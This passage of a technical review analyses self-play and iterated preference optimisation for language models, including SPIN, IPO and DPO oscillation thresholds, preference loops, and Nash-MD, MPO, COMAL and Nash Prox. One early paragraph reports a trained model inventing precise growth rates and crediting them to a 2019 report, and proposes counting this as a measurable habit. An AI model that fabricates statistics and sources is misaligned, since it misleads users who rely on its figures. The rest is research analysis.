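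Li and colleagues found less instability with SPIN. They trained three models for three rounds, with five random seeds. SPIN's average over four benchmarks rose every round for two of the models and fell by 0.1 points in the last round for the third. SPIN's instability therefore seems to depend on the starting model and settings. After three rounds, SPACE was 0.3 to 0.9 points ahead of SPIN, and SPIF was 0.7 to 1.9 points ahead. In a six-round run, SPIF levelled off after the third round, which is consistent with training toward a fixed set of answers.

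None of these scores shows whether a particular habit returned. Sample answers printed by Chen and colleagues suggest that inventing statistics would be an easy habit to track. Asked how people commute in Southampton, the original model invented exact percentages, and the model after one round of training did not. Asked about the economy of Horsham, the model after three rounds gave precise growth rates and credited them to a 2019 report, although the target answer said that the data were unavailable. Two examples are too few to show that the habit returned, but counting invented statistics in the output of each saved model would show whether it does.

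### Older opponents and a tie to the first model

*SPACE* cites two groups that tried to stabilise SPIN. One of these attempts, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), adds a KL penalty towards the base model. With weights α and 1 − α on the two penalties, this is the same as replacing πₜ in the score with a reference proportional to

πₜ(y)^α · π_base(y)^(1−α).

The penalty limits how far the model can drift over many rounds, but it also moves the fixed point. If the negatives still come from the latest model, then at λ = 1 and α = 0.5 the ideal update converges to a model with a third of the base model's log error.

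Another approach keeps older opponents. From its second round, SPIN trains on answers from the last two models, and *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) extends this to three. As with GAD's pool, old answers keep earlier mistakes among the negatives but bias the critic. For the ideal update near the human distribution, the smallest λ that avoids growing swings rises from 0.5 to 0.67 with three equally weighted opponents. The penalty towards the base model, at α = 0.5, raises this minimum by the same amount.

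*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents T-SPIN, which adds answers from the initial model to the training comparisons. The new model is trained to prefer human answers to the previous model's, and the previous model's to the initial model's. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the first does not.

T-SPIN also drops the previous model from the score and uses α log π(y) alone, because under SPIN human answers ended up with higher scores but lower probabilities than generated ones. Wang and colleagues report that T-SPIN improves more steadily than SPIN.

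Dropping the previous model, however, means that the human distribution is generally no longer a fixed point. Suppose humans and the previous model both write A 80% of the time and B 20%. Pairs that favour A are then as common as pairs that favour B, so the first comparison has its lowest loss when the new model writes both equally often. The second comparison favours whichever answer has become more common since the start of training. The two would balance at 80% only by coincidence, so a model that had reached the human distribution would usually move away from it.

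## Iterated preference optimisation on preferences that form a loop

SPIN never compares two generated answers, so its preferences can't form a loop. In other methods, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, the model trains on those picks, and the next round starts from the new model. If the judge's preferences form a loop, this procedure can cycle forever, even if the judge is fixed.

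### Where loops come from

Majorities can form a loop even when every person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The loop remains if the groups are unequal, as long as each is smaller than half. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly proposes that a language model may judge by one of several consistent rankings each time, so that only its pooled choices form a loop.

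A single judge can also produce a loop by judging different pairs by different criteria. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity.

Policies can form a preference loop even when the answers they choose from do not. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins. One policy picks uniformly at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Yet a policy that always answers 9 never loses. A late checkpoint that loses to an early one is therefore weaker evidence of a preference loop among answers than it seems, and testing for one would also require comparing individual answers to the same prompt.

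### A model of repeated training

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated training on one prompt with K possible answers. The judge prefers answer i to answer j with a fixed probability P(i, j). Each round uses Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the squared-loss relative of DPO that AdvGame also tried, which maximises

E[P(i, j)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with i drawn from the policy π and j from the comparison data μ.

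The exact solution is

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp(β · w(i)), where w(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) μ(j).

So w(i) is the average win rate of answer i against the answers in the data. Here β is the strength of the update, which is the inverse of the penalty coefficient that earlier sections called β.

Two further settings determine how much each round depends on the one before:

π_ref at round t ∝ πₜ^α · π_base^(1−α)

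μ at round t = λ πₜ + (1 − λ) π₀

The parameter α controls how far the reference follows the current policy. The reference stays fixed at α = 0, as in AdvGame, and is always the latest model at α = 1, as in SPIN. The parameter λ is the share of on-policy data, and the rest comes from a fixed source π₀.

The comparison data matter because an answer can have a high win rate against one set of answers and a low one against another. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's ideal solution is the same for every choice of comparison data only if the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, a change in the policy changes the data, which changes the ideal solution for the next round.

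### The threshold for three answers

Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability ½ + a, where a is the margin of the loop. Suppose π_base and π₀ are both uniform. If the policy is also uniform, all three answers have a win rate of ½ and the next round leaves the policy unchanged, so (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is a fixed point.

To see whether the policy returns there after a small disturbance, write π = ⅓ + δ, where the three components of δ add up to zero. The update then does three things:

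1. The reference contributes α log π, and since log(⅓ + δ) ≈ log ⅓ + 3δ, the log-probabilities shift by 3αδ.
2. The win rates contribute βλSδ, where S is the matrix of preferences minus ½. Its rows are (0, a, −a), (−a, 0, a) and (a, −a, 0).
3. Turning log-probabilities back into probabilities multiplies small shifts by ⅓ near the uniform policy.

The disturbance in the next round is therefore

δ′ = αδ + (βλ/3) Sδ.

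For disturbances that add up to zero, S² = −3a², so the eigenvalues of S are ±i√3a and those of the whole update are

α ± iβλa/√3.

The real part shrinks the disturbance and the imaginary part rotates it. Its size is multiplied each round by the modulus of the eigenvalues, so the uniform policy is unstable when

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

If a = 0.3, each answer in the loop beats the next 80% of the time and the condition becomes α² + 0.03(βλ)² > 1. The table gives the threshold for βλ and a lower value below which a separate theorem guarantees convergence.

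| α | Convergence guaranteed for βλ below | Unstable for βλ above | Rounds per cycle at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 1 | No guarantee | Any positive value | – |

The margin matters as much as the update strength. In the earlier example, the three equal groups of annotators give a margin of a = 1/6, which raises the threshold at α = 0.5 from 5 to 9.

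At α = 1, the squared distance from the uniform policy grows by a factor of 1 + a²β²λ²/3 per round, as in the xy game with a step size of η = aβλ/√3. Policies far from uniform also move further away. Each round multiplies the probability of answer i by exp(βλm(i)), where m(i) is its win rate against the current policy minus ½, and then divides by a normalising sum Z. The policy beats itself exactly half the time, so m averages zero under π, and because the exponential function curves upwards, Z is at least 1. The KL divergence from the uniform policy to π rises by log Z per round, so it grows every round from any starting point except the uniform policy.

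When α is below 1, the fixed reference stops the swings from growing without limit. Each entry in the next table gives the shares of A, B and C under the full update with α = 0.5 and a = 0.3, starting from a policy that slightly favours A.

| Round | βλ = 4 | βλ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% / 30% / 30% | 40% / 30% / 30% |
| 5 | 33% / 36% / 31% | 87% / 6% / 7% |
| 6 | 35% / 34% / 31% | 23% / 1% / 77% |
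| 7 | 35% / 32% / 33% | 2% / 18% / 80% |
| 8 | 34% / 32% / 35% | 0% / 88% / 11% |
| 9 | 32% / 33% / 35% | 34% / 65% / 1% |
| 10 | 32% / 34% / 34% | 92% / 7% / 1% |

At βλ = 10, the policy moves from A to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and back to A. A developer would release a model that nearly always answers B if they stopped at round 8, or A if they stopped at round 10, although neither is better overall under the judge's preferences.

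### Between the guarantee and the threshold

Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers any preferences and any number of answers. The policy converges to a single fixed point, wherever it starts, if

α + (βλ/2) · ‖S‖ < 1,

where ‖S‖ is the most that S can stretch a vector. In the three-answer loop ‖S‖ is √3a, or 0.52, which gives the limit of 1.9 at α = 0.5.

This limit is far below 5 for two reasons. First, the proof must cover every policy, so it uses the largest factor by which turning log-probabilities into probabilities can multiply a shift. This factor is ½ when the policy is split between two answers, but only ⅓ near the uniform policy, and using ⅓ would raise the limit to 2.9. Second, the proof adds the two effects on the disturbance as if they pointed the same way, but in this loop they are at right angles. Combining them by Pythagoras' theorem gives 5.

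When βλ is between 1.9 and 5, a policy that starts close enough to uniform converges, but neither theorem covers a policy that starts far from uniform. Iterating the update from one distant start suggests that these policies can converge too. With βλ = 4 and 91% of the probability on A at the start, the three probabilities after ten rounds are 27%, 33% and 39%.

The gap between the two conditions is much larger when there are many answers. Suppose 1,001 answers lie on a circle and each beats the 500 that follow it with probability 0.8. The same linear analysis gives a threshold of about 4.5 for α = 0.5, almost the same as with three answers. The guarantee covers only values of βλ below about 0.005, because ‖S‖ grows with the number of answers while the factor of ½ stays fixed. Language models can write far more than 1,001 answers, so the guarantee is of little use for choosing settings, although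 it does show which way to change them.

### DPO, and rounds that stop early

For DPO, Chen and colleagues derive the condition α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 ≥ 1. The threshold for βλ is a quarter of IPO's, or 1.25 at α = 0.5 and a = 0.3. It is four times lower because DPO converts win rates into Bradley-Terry scores, and near an even match, a change of one percentage point in the win rate changes the score by 0.04.

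Ordinary settings are well above this threshold. AdvGame's penalty coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10. If the data are fully on-policy and the model reaches the ideal solution every round, DPO with that coefficient would oscillate on a loop with a = 0.3 at any α.

Real training seldom reaches the ideal solution, as SPIN's stability at λ = 0.1 suggested. Suppose each round moves the log-probabilities only a fraction s of the way there. The eigenvalues become

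1 − s + s(α ± iβλa/√3)

for IPO. At α = 0.5, βλ = 10 and a = 0.3, the full update multiplies a small disturbance by 1.8 per round. With s = 0.1 the factor is 0.97, and the policy slowly converges. Any s below about 0.31 is enough in this case. But at α = 1 the real part stays at 1 for every s, so stopping early slows the spiral without reversing it. A developer who replaces the reference with the latest model every round can't rely on short rounds to stop a cycle.

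### The same settings without a loop

The settings that cause oscillation when preferences form a loop can drive the policy towards a single answer when they don't. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences. Under these, the answers can be ranked so that, for any three, the preference for the highest over the lowest is at least as strong as the preference for the highest over the middle or for the middle over the lowest. Every Bradley-Terry model meets this condition.

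Two answers are enough to show how it works. Let the judge prefer A to B 80% of the time, the same margin as in the loop. A's win rate is then 0.3 above B's whatever the comparison data. With a uniform base reference, the logarithm r of the ratio of A's share to B's follows

rₜ₊₁ = αrₜ + 0.3β,

and converges to 0.3β/(1 − α) if α is below 1. At β = 5 and α = 0.5, this is 3, so the policy ends up answering A 95% of the time. At α = 0.9 it is 15, and B appears about once in 3 million answers. At α = 1, r grows by 1.5 every round and B's share goes to zero.

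The policy has converged here, and if A is a correct proof and B a wrong one, the developer wants it to concentrate on A. For a poem or a piece of advice, the developer may not want this, because one in five judgments favoured B. Further training can't easily bring B back, because once the model almost never writes B, methods such as GRPO that learn from sampled answers get almost no comparisons that include it.

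Chen and colleagues express the degree of concentration through βλ/(1 − α) and say that more on-policy data strengthens the concentration. The λ seems to be a mistake, because their update multiplies the win rates by β alone and their parallel theorem for DPO has β/(1 − α). Their lower bound on the top answer's share still holds, since λ is never above 1, but it doesn't show how λ affects concentration, and in the two-answer example λ has no effect.

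Real preferences may combine a ranking with a loop. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs sets of four answers in which one beats the other three, and those three beat one another in a loop. In its experiments, the preference models learned the dominant answer first, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and learned the loop only after that.

A loop among answers that all lose to a dominant answer is much less likely to make the policy cycle. If the three looped answers have a combined share q of the policy's output, the same linearisation gives eigenvalues of α ± iβλaq/√3, so the loop's effect shrinks in proportion to q. If the dominant answer beats each of the others 80% of the time, with a = 0.3 in the loop and α = 0.5, oscillation would require βλq to exceed 5. A larger β strengthens the rotation but also moves probability to the dominant answer, which reduces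 q, and βλq never rises above about 1. Cycling therefore requires a loop among the best answers, or at least among answers that the policy still writes often.

### The HelpSteer simulations

To test the model on more varied preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset from NVIDIA in which people rated 35,331 model answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They selected four answers for each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair they picked one of the five attributes at random and set

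P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)),

where s is the answer's score on that attribute. Of the resulting matrices, 118 contained a loop and 4,924 were strongly transitive. They excluded the other 2,455. They then iterated the update 3,000 times on each remaining matrix, starting from a uniform policy.

On the matrices with loops, oscillation grew on average when either α or βλ increased. The amount varied widely between matrices, perhaps partly because some also contain a fourth answer that is better than those in the loop. In the example Chen and colleagues plot, three answers form a loop in which each beats the next 73% of the time, and the policy oscillates persistently at α = 0.45 and βλ = 8. They list a second oscillating setting as α = 0.9 and βλ = 0.4, but the 0.4 is probably a misprint for 4, because at 0.4 small disturbances would shrink by more than 9% a round.

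On the strongly transitive matrices, raising α or β drove the final entropy close to zero. The main plots label β as βλ, but Chen and colleagues held λ at 0.5 there, so only β changed. When they varied λ separately, more on-policy data slightly raised the final entropy for both IPO and DPO. This contradicts their general claim that on-policy sampling strengthens concentration. On matrices with loops, a larger λ increased the oscillation, as the threshold predicts.

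DPO's oscillations depended strongly on β and λ but hardly on α. This is because, in the formula, the term with β and λ is 7.7 at βλ = 4 and a = 0.3, while α² can't exceed 1.

Another set of simulations replaced each preference with the result of five simulated comparisons, which stayed fixed for the whole run. The policy still converged, concentrated or oscillated, depending on the settings. When it oscillated strongly, the timing of the swings varied with the sample of comparisons, so they partly cancelled in the average curve. In real training, a policy that cycles out of step on many prompts could likewise have an average win rate that looks steady, and so could a curve averaged over several random seeds.

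These experiments test the equations without a language model. Each "policy" is four probabilities that a formula updates exactly. A real model shares parameters across prompts, must estimate preferences from limited data, and can write far more than four answers.

The loops are also partly artificial. Scores on a single attribute can't form a loop, so all 118 loops depend on the random switch of attribute between pairs, and no annotator judged the pairs that way. The procedure also treats a higher verbosity score as a reason to prefer an answer, though many readers would prefer the shorter one. Chen and colleagues conclude that oscillation arises broadly in preferences generated from real human feedback, but the simulations can't show that the raters themselves would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) made its test sets in a similar way, by changing the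 criterion between pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. These sets of 216 to 363 examples don't measure how common loops are either.

### How often judges' preferences loop

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured non-transitivity more directly, in language models that act as judges. The study compared the answers of three models at a time on the instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. It presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the judge's bias towards one position. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, whichever models it compared.

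On long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports preference loops in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures don't measure how often human preferences loop.

Random error alone could produce rates like these. Suppose a judge has a true ranking of three answers but gets each comparison right only with probability p, independently of the others. A loop appears if it gets exactly the comparison between best and worst wrong, or exactly the other two, so the probability is

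p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

A judge that is right 95% of the time produces loops in 4.8% of cases, and one that chooses at random produces them in 25%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to 25%. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't distinguish between the answers, so its choices reflected its biases instead.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) treats most observed loops as noise, because removing them improved model ranking, answer selection and instruction tuning. This supports the noise explanation but doesn't prove it, since benchmarks that rank everything on one scale could also reward removing genuine loops. A better test would be to repeat each comparison many times with varied wording and order, because averaging the results should remove loops due to random error but not genuine ones.

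Averaging over prompts removes nearly all of these loops. With the same balanced comparisons, Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. That is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for training, because a model can answer each prompt differently and so can follow a loop on one prompt even if that loop cancels out in the average.

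The loops that do exist may often be weak. Xu and colleagues' results for GPT-4-Turbo and the research reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) indicate that loops are more common between answers of similar quality, where the judge's preferences are likely to be close to 50%. At a = 0.05, when each answer beats the next only 55% of the time, the threshold at α = 0.5 rises from 5 to 30 for IPO and from 1.25 to 7.5 for DPO. DPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and fully on-policy data would still exceed the DPO threshold if every round reached the ideal solution, but training would not oscillate if each round went less than about 63% of the way.

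## Anchoring self-play to a reference policy: Nash-MD, MPO, COMAL and Nash Prox

Stopping each round early can damp a cycle, but it doesn't tell developers what policy training should reach when preferences form a loop. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a target. It replaces the reward model with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which reads two answers and estimates how often people would prefer the first. The target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

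max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

The solution is the equilibrium policy of self-play under a preference judge.

In the paper's example with three answers, 30% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, 35% prefer 3 to 2, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score always gives answer 1. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 each with probability 35%, and answer 3 with probability 30%. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to answer 2, while the equilibrium policy would change only slightly.

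A reward model's scores also depend on which answers it was trained to compare, but an ideal preference model's output for a given pair doesn't. Developers can therefore keep the preference model and add data as the policy changes, although a real preference model can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

### How a penalty bends the orbit inward

The paper adds a KL penalty of strength τ towards a reference policy μ. Each player pays for its own distance from μ, so the first player's payoff becomes

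P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ).

This penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. The xy game shows how the penalty helps training reach it. Let the generator pay (τ/2)x² and the critic (τ/2)y². With steps of size η, the updates are

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)xₜ − ηyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)yₜ + ηxₜ

and the squared distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of (1 − ητ)² + η² per step. The η² still pushes the pair outward, but the penalty pulls both players back. With η = 0.1, the pull wins once τ exceeds about 0.05. At τ = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.61 of its initial value after 100 steps, instead of growing to 1.64 times that value.

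### Nash-MD

Nash-MD takes its name from mirror descent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round has two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference: πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Shift this mixture towards the answers that do well against it: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ^μ)).

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game also starts from the mixture, but its opponent is the current policy, so it is the same as Chen and colleagues' model of repeated training with fully on-policy data and α = 1 − ητ. Playing against the mixture, as Nash-MD does, also damps the opponent's swings. Near the uniform policy in a three-answer loop, this raises the oscillation threshold by a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.5 and a margin of 0.3, the threshold rises from 5 to 10.

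With a step size that shrinks over time, the last policy after T rounds satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where π*_τ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. The theorem assumes that training can set each answer's probability separately and that preferences are known exactly. Its bound is slow when the penalty is weak. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 800,000 at τ = 0.01.

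The researchers also trained language models to summarise text, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version gave the reference a weight of 12.5% in the opponent's mixture. It beat a model trained by pure self-play in 59.2% of comparisons and one trained only against the fixed reference in 83.7%. They didn't tune the methods individually and say the experiment was not meant to show that one is superior.

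### An equilibrium of a different game

The penalty also changes the equilibrium. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with three answers in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% and A beats C 80%. Without the penalty, the equilibrium is 36% A, 27% B and 36% C. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. At τ = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium is about 27.5% A, 28% B and 44.5% C, and a policy that always answers C beats it 53% of the time. At τ = 0.01, the best opponent beats the penalised equilibrium only about 50.5% of the time.

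A general bound follows from the definition. Since π*_τ gets a penalised payoff of at least ½ against any rival π′,

P(π*_τ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ − τ · [KL(π′ ‖ μ) − KL(π*_τ ‖ μ)].

The guarantee therefore gets weaker for rivals further from the reference. At τ = 0.01, it guarantees nothing against a rival 50 nats further away than the equilibrium policy. Whether this bias matters depends on why the developer included the penalty. If the preference model is unreliable far from the reference, losing to distant rivals according to that model may be acceptable.

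### Averaging past policies

Averaging over past policies avoids the bias. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's past policies, and the mixtures converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

For COMAL's longest runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the whole mixture would mean storing 18 checkpoints, or about 288 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In an earlier version of *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) say they know of no one who has averaged the outputs of language models in this way. Choosing one saved model per prompt takes no more computation per answer than using a single model, so the extra demand is mainly on memory. An equal mixture also uses the weaker early models as often as the late ones, which matters more after 18 rounds than in a theorem about the long run.

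Nash-EMA, also from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoids the storage by averaging the models' weights and playing against the averaged model. In the summarisation experiment, the averaged model beat the last model in 65.9% of comparisons when the average moved slowly, and in 48.0% when the average moved twice as fast.

### Moving the reference to each solution

COMAL and MPO, the method of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, keep a single policy and remove the bias by moving the reference. In theory, both follow the same loop:

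1. Use the initial model as the reference.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game penalised towards that reference.
3. Make this equilibrium policy the new reference and return to step 2.

If the reference is already an equilibrium of the original game, neither player can gain by leaving it, so the loop stays there. In the xy game, solving the game with a penalty for moving away from the reference gives a pair whose distance from equilibrium is τ/√(1 + τ²) times the reference's distance. With τ = 0.1 and a first reference at distance 1, the next three references are at distances 0.0995, 0.0099 and 0.001.

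A stronger penalty makes each penalised game easier to solve but leaves the solution closer to the old reference. With η = 0.1, reducing the error within one penalised game by a factor of ten takes 24 gradient steps at τ = 1 and 463 at τ = 0.1. But the reference has to move seven times at τ = 1 to make as much progress as it makes in one move at τ = 0.1.

The reference must not move too soon. If it moves after every gradient step, each step starts at the reference, where the penalty's gradient is zero. The players then spiral outward as they would without the penalty.

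Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game if the initial reference gives every answer a positive probability. They solve each penalised game with magnetic mirror descent, which reduces the distance to that game's solution by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step if η is small enough.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any τ, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the model never increases when the reference moves, and that the last iterate converges. Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the initial model can write. This assumption will hardly ever hold in practice, because every answer an equilibrium policy uses must win exactly half the time against that policy. A language model gives some probability to every string, so even gibberish would have to win that often.

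They also prove convergence when each penalised game is solved only approximately. They present this as an advantage over MPO, although Wang and colleagues also state an extension to approximate solutions. None of these results covers a neural network whose shared parameters link the probabilities of different answers.

### COMAL on three answers

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on their three-answer game. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time, as strong updates did in Chen and colleagues' model.

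Iterative IPO, which moves its reference to the latest policy each round, also cycled. Its exact solution is one step of multiplicative weights, so it responds to the opponent's old policy instead of finding a policy that still performs well after the opponent adapts. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which approximates the same step, behaved similarly. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which keeps its reference fixed, converged to the equilibrium of the penalised game, not the original game. Only COMAL reached the original equilibrium, and its gap fell by many orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations.

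This result supports the theory directly, because the equilibrium is known and the gap can be computed exactly.

### COMAL on language models

For language models, Liu and colleagues approximately solved the penalised games with INPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback instructions for 18 iterations of about 10,000 instructions each, updating the reference policy every six iterations. They used the same judge to pick the preferred answers during training and to decide the later comparisons on AlpacaEval's instructions.

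| COMAL's win rate against | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The judge averages the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, to simulate annotators who disagree. But two equally weighted models of this kind can't form a loop. If answer A scores higher than B by u under one model and by v under the other, the average favours A when

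σ(u) + σ(v) > 1, which is the same as u + v > 0.

The judge therefore favours whichever answer has the higher total score, so its preferences among answers can't form a loop. These experiments show that COMAL can produce strong models, but they don't test whether it resolves such loops.

The 2024 version did use a judge whose preferences could form loops, because it compared answers in pairs. After up to 42 iterations with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, COMAL's best checkpoint beat iterative IPO's in 55.9% of comparisons and the better of two INPO runs in 51.3%. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the second result is within one standard error of 50%.

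With Llama 3, iterative IPO and INPO got sharply worse in the seventh iteration. Since this judge's preferences can't form a loop among answers, the drop must have another cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's extensive earlier training made it harder to improve. Giving INPO a stronger penalty from the start prevented the drop but also limited the gains, and COMAL beat this version in 86.1% of comparisons.

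On Llama 3, COMAL raised its KL penalty coefficient from 0.002 to 0.1 after the first six iterations. Neither INPO run did this, so part of COMAL's advantage may come from the change in coefficient rather than from moving the reference. The Qwen2.5 comparison is cleaner because every method kept the coefficient at 0.002.

These settings are also far outside the range the theory covers. The guarantee for solving a penalised game requires η to be at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). The coefficient of 0.002 is 1/η, so η was 500. Liu and colleagues set ητ to 1/3, which makes τ about 0.00067 and limits η to about 0.0013, roughly 375,000 times smaller than the value used. Even with the coefficient at 0.1, η was about 150 times too large. Each iteration probably stopped far short of its ideal solution, which may have kept training stable, but the theorem doesn't explain that stability.

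### What MPO's training code solves

MPO's implementation differs from its theory in another way. In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, the opponent's answers come from the reference policy, and both stay fixed until the next scheduled move. If training ran to its optimum in between, the new policy would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ).

This is again a multiplicative-weights step, which finds the best response to the old policy rather than the equilibrium of the penalised game. In the xy game at τ = 1, solving the penalised game cuts the distance from equilibrium by 29%, but having each player respond to the other's old position increases it by 41%. MPO takes only a limited number of gradient steps before each move, which makes the rotation smaller but doesn't reverse it.

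The experiments were unlikely to expose this problem. Wang and colleagues chose safety for the first one because it is a single, well-defined dimension, so the preferences probably contain no strong loop. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for three rounds against a preference model of the same size. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 51.8% of cases after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1% of comparisons and tied in 54.2%.

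Over four rounds of training for general ability, Llama-3-8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 33.9, with most of the gain in the first round.

Keeping the reference fixed gave worse results in an ablation, as the theory predicts. But updating the reference also lets the model drift further from where it began, because the penalty only measures distance from the latest reference. The ablation doesn't show whether the better results come from this extra drift or from convergence to a better equilibrium.

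It may also matter whether the penalty is applied to the reward or to the loss. In a variant called MPO-RT, Wang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The two forms are equivalent in theory, but on a safety measure where lower is better, MPO-RT went from 6.4 to −4.8 over three rounds, while MPO reached −11.4. MPO-RT's penalty coefficient was also ten times smaller, so the form of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

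### Nash Prox and the stability of plain self-play

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies whose probabilities depend on shared parameters, as a language model's do. It begins with self-play policy gradient, in which the model writes two answers, a judge compares them, and the update makes the winner more likely while a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed reference. This method is equivalent to online IPO.

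They prove that the last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium if

τm ≥ G².

Here G limits how fast the policy can change with its parameters, and m measures how strongly the gradient points towards improvement when the policy is far from its best response. The theorem also assumes that a small gradient means the policy is nearly optimal, which rules out getting stuck at a poor solution. With noisy gradients, the batch size has to grow during training.

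The proof requires the condition because each update changes the opponent as well as the player. This moves the best response, and a weak penalty lets it move a long way. With the proof's constants, τ must be about 13 for rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty that strong would outweigh almost any preference. Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition reflects a limit on stability or only a weakness of the proof.

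Their remedy keeps the first penalty and adds a second, towards the previous solution. Together the penalties can be strong enough to satisfy the condition even if τ is small. Unlike COMAL, this loop converges to the equilibrium of the game penalised towards the original reference, so it stabilises training but doesn't remove the bias.

Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the previous solution with a moving average of the model's weights. AdvGame also uses moving averages, but uses them in place of the opponent's texts, which speeds up the outward spiral in the xy game. An average used as an anchor can instead pull the players towards equilibrium. Suppose each player has a penalty of strength 1 for distance from its own average position, and the average moves 5% of the way to the newest position at each step. With η = 0.1, the pair's distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by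 about 1.6% per step.

In a small synthetic game, Nash Prox came closer to the penalised equilibrium than four other methods, on average across 25 random seeds. Online DPO diverged, and the distance from equilibrium didn't fall steadily for any of the other methods. Tiapkin and colleagues take this as a direct demonstration that the stability condition is necessary. The results don't show this, because a method can converge without improving at every step.

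Tiapkin and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and used a separate 27-billion-parameter judge to compare the resulting models. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, 56.3% with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO. The 99.9% confidence intervals for the last two were ±1.7 points. Online DPO also beat online IPO, although it had diverged in the synthetic game, so a method can do well against other language models without converging in small games. They left out Nash-MD because sampling from its mixture was too slow, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

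### Win rates and distance from equilibrium

A high win rate against the starting model is weak evidence of convergence. In the summarisation experiment, the model trained with ordinary RLHF had the highest win rate against the starting model, 99.0%, but lost to the best Nash-MD model in 59.8% of comparisons. On Llama 3, COMAL had a lower win rate against the starting model than iterative IPO, 90.4% compared with 94.2%, but beat iterative IPO head to head.

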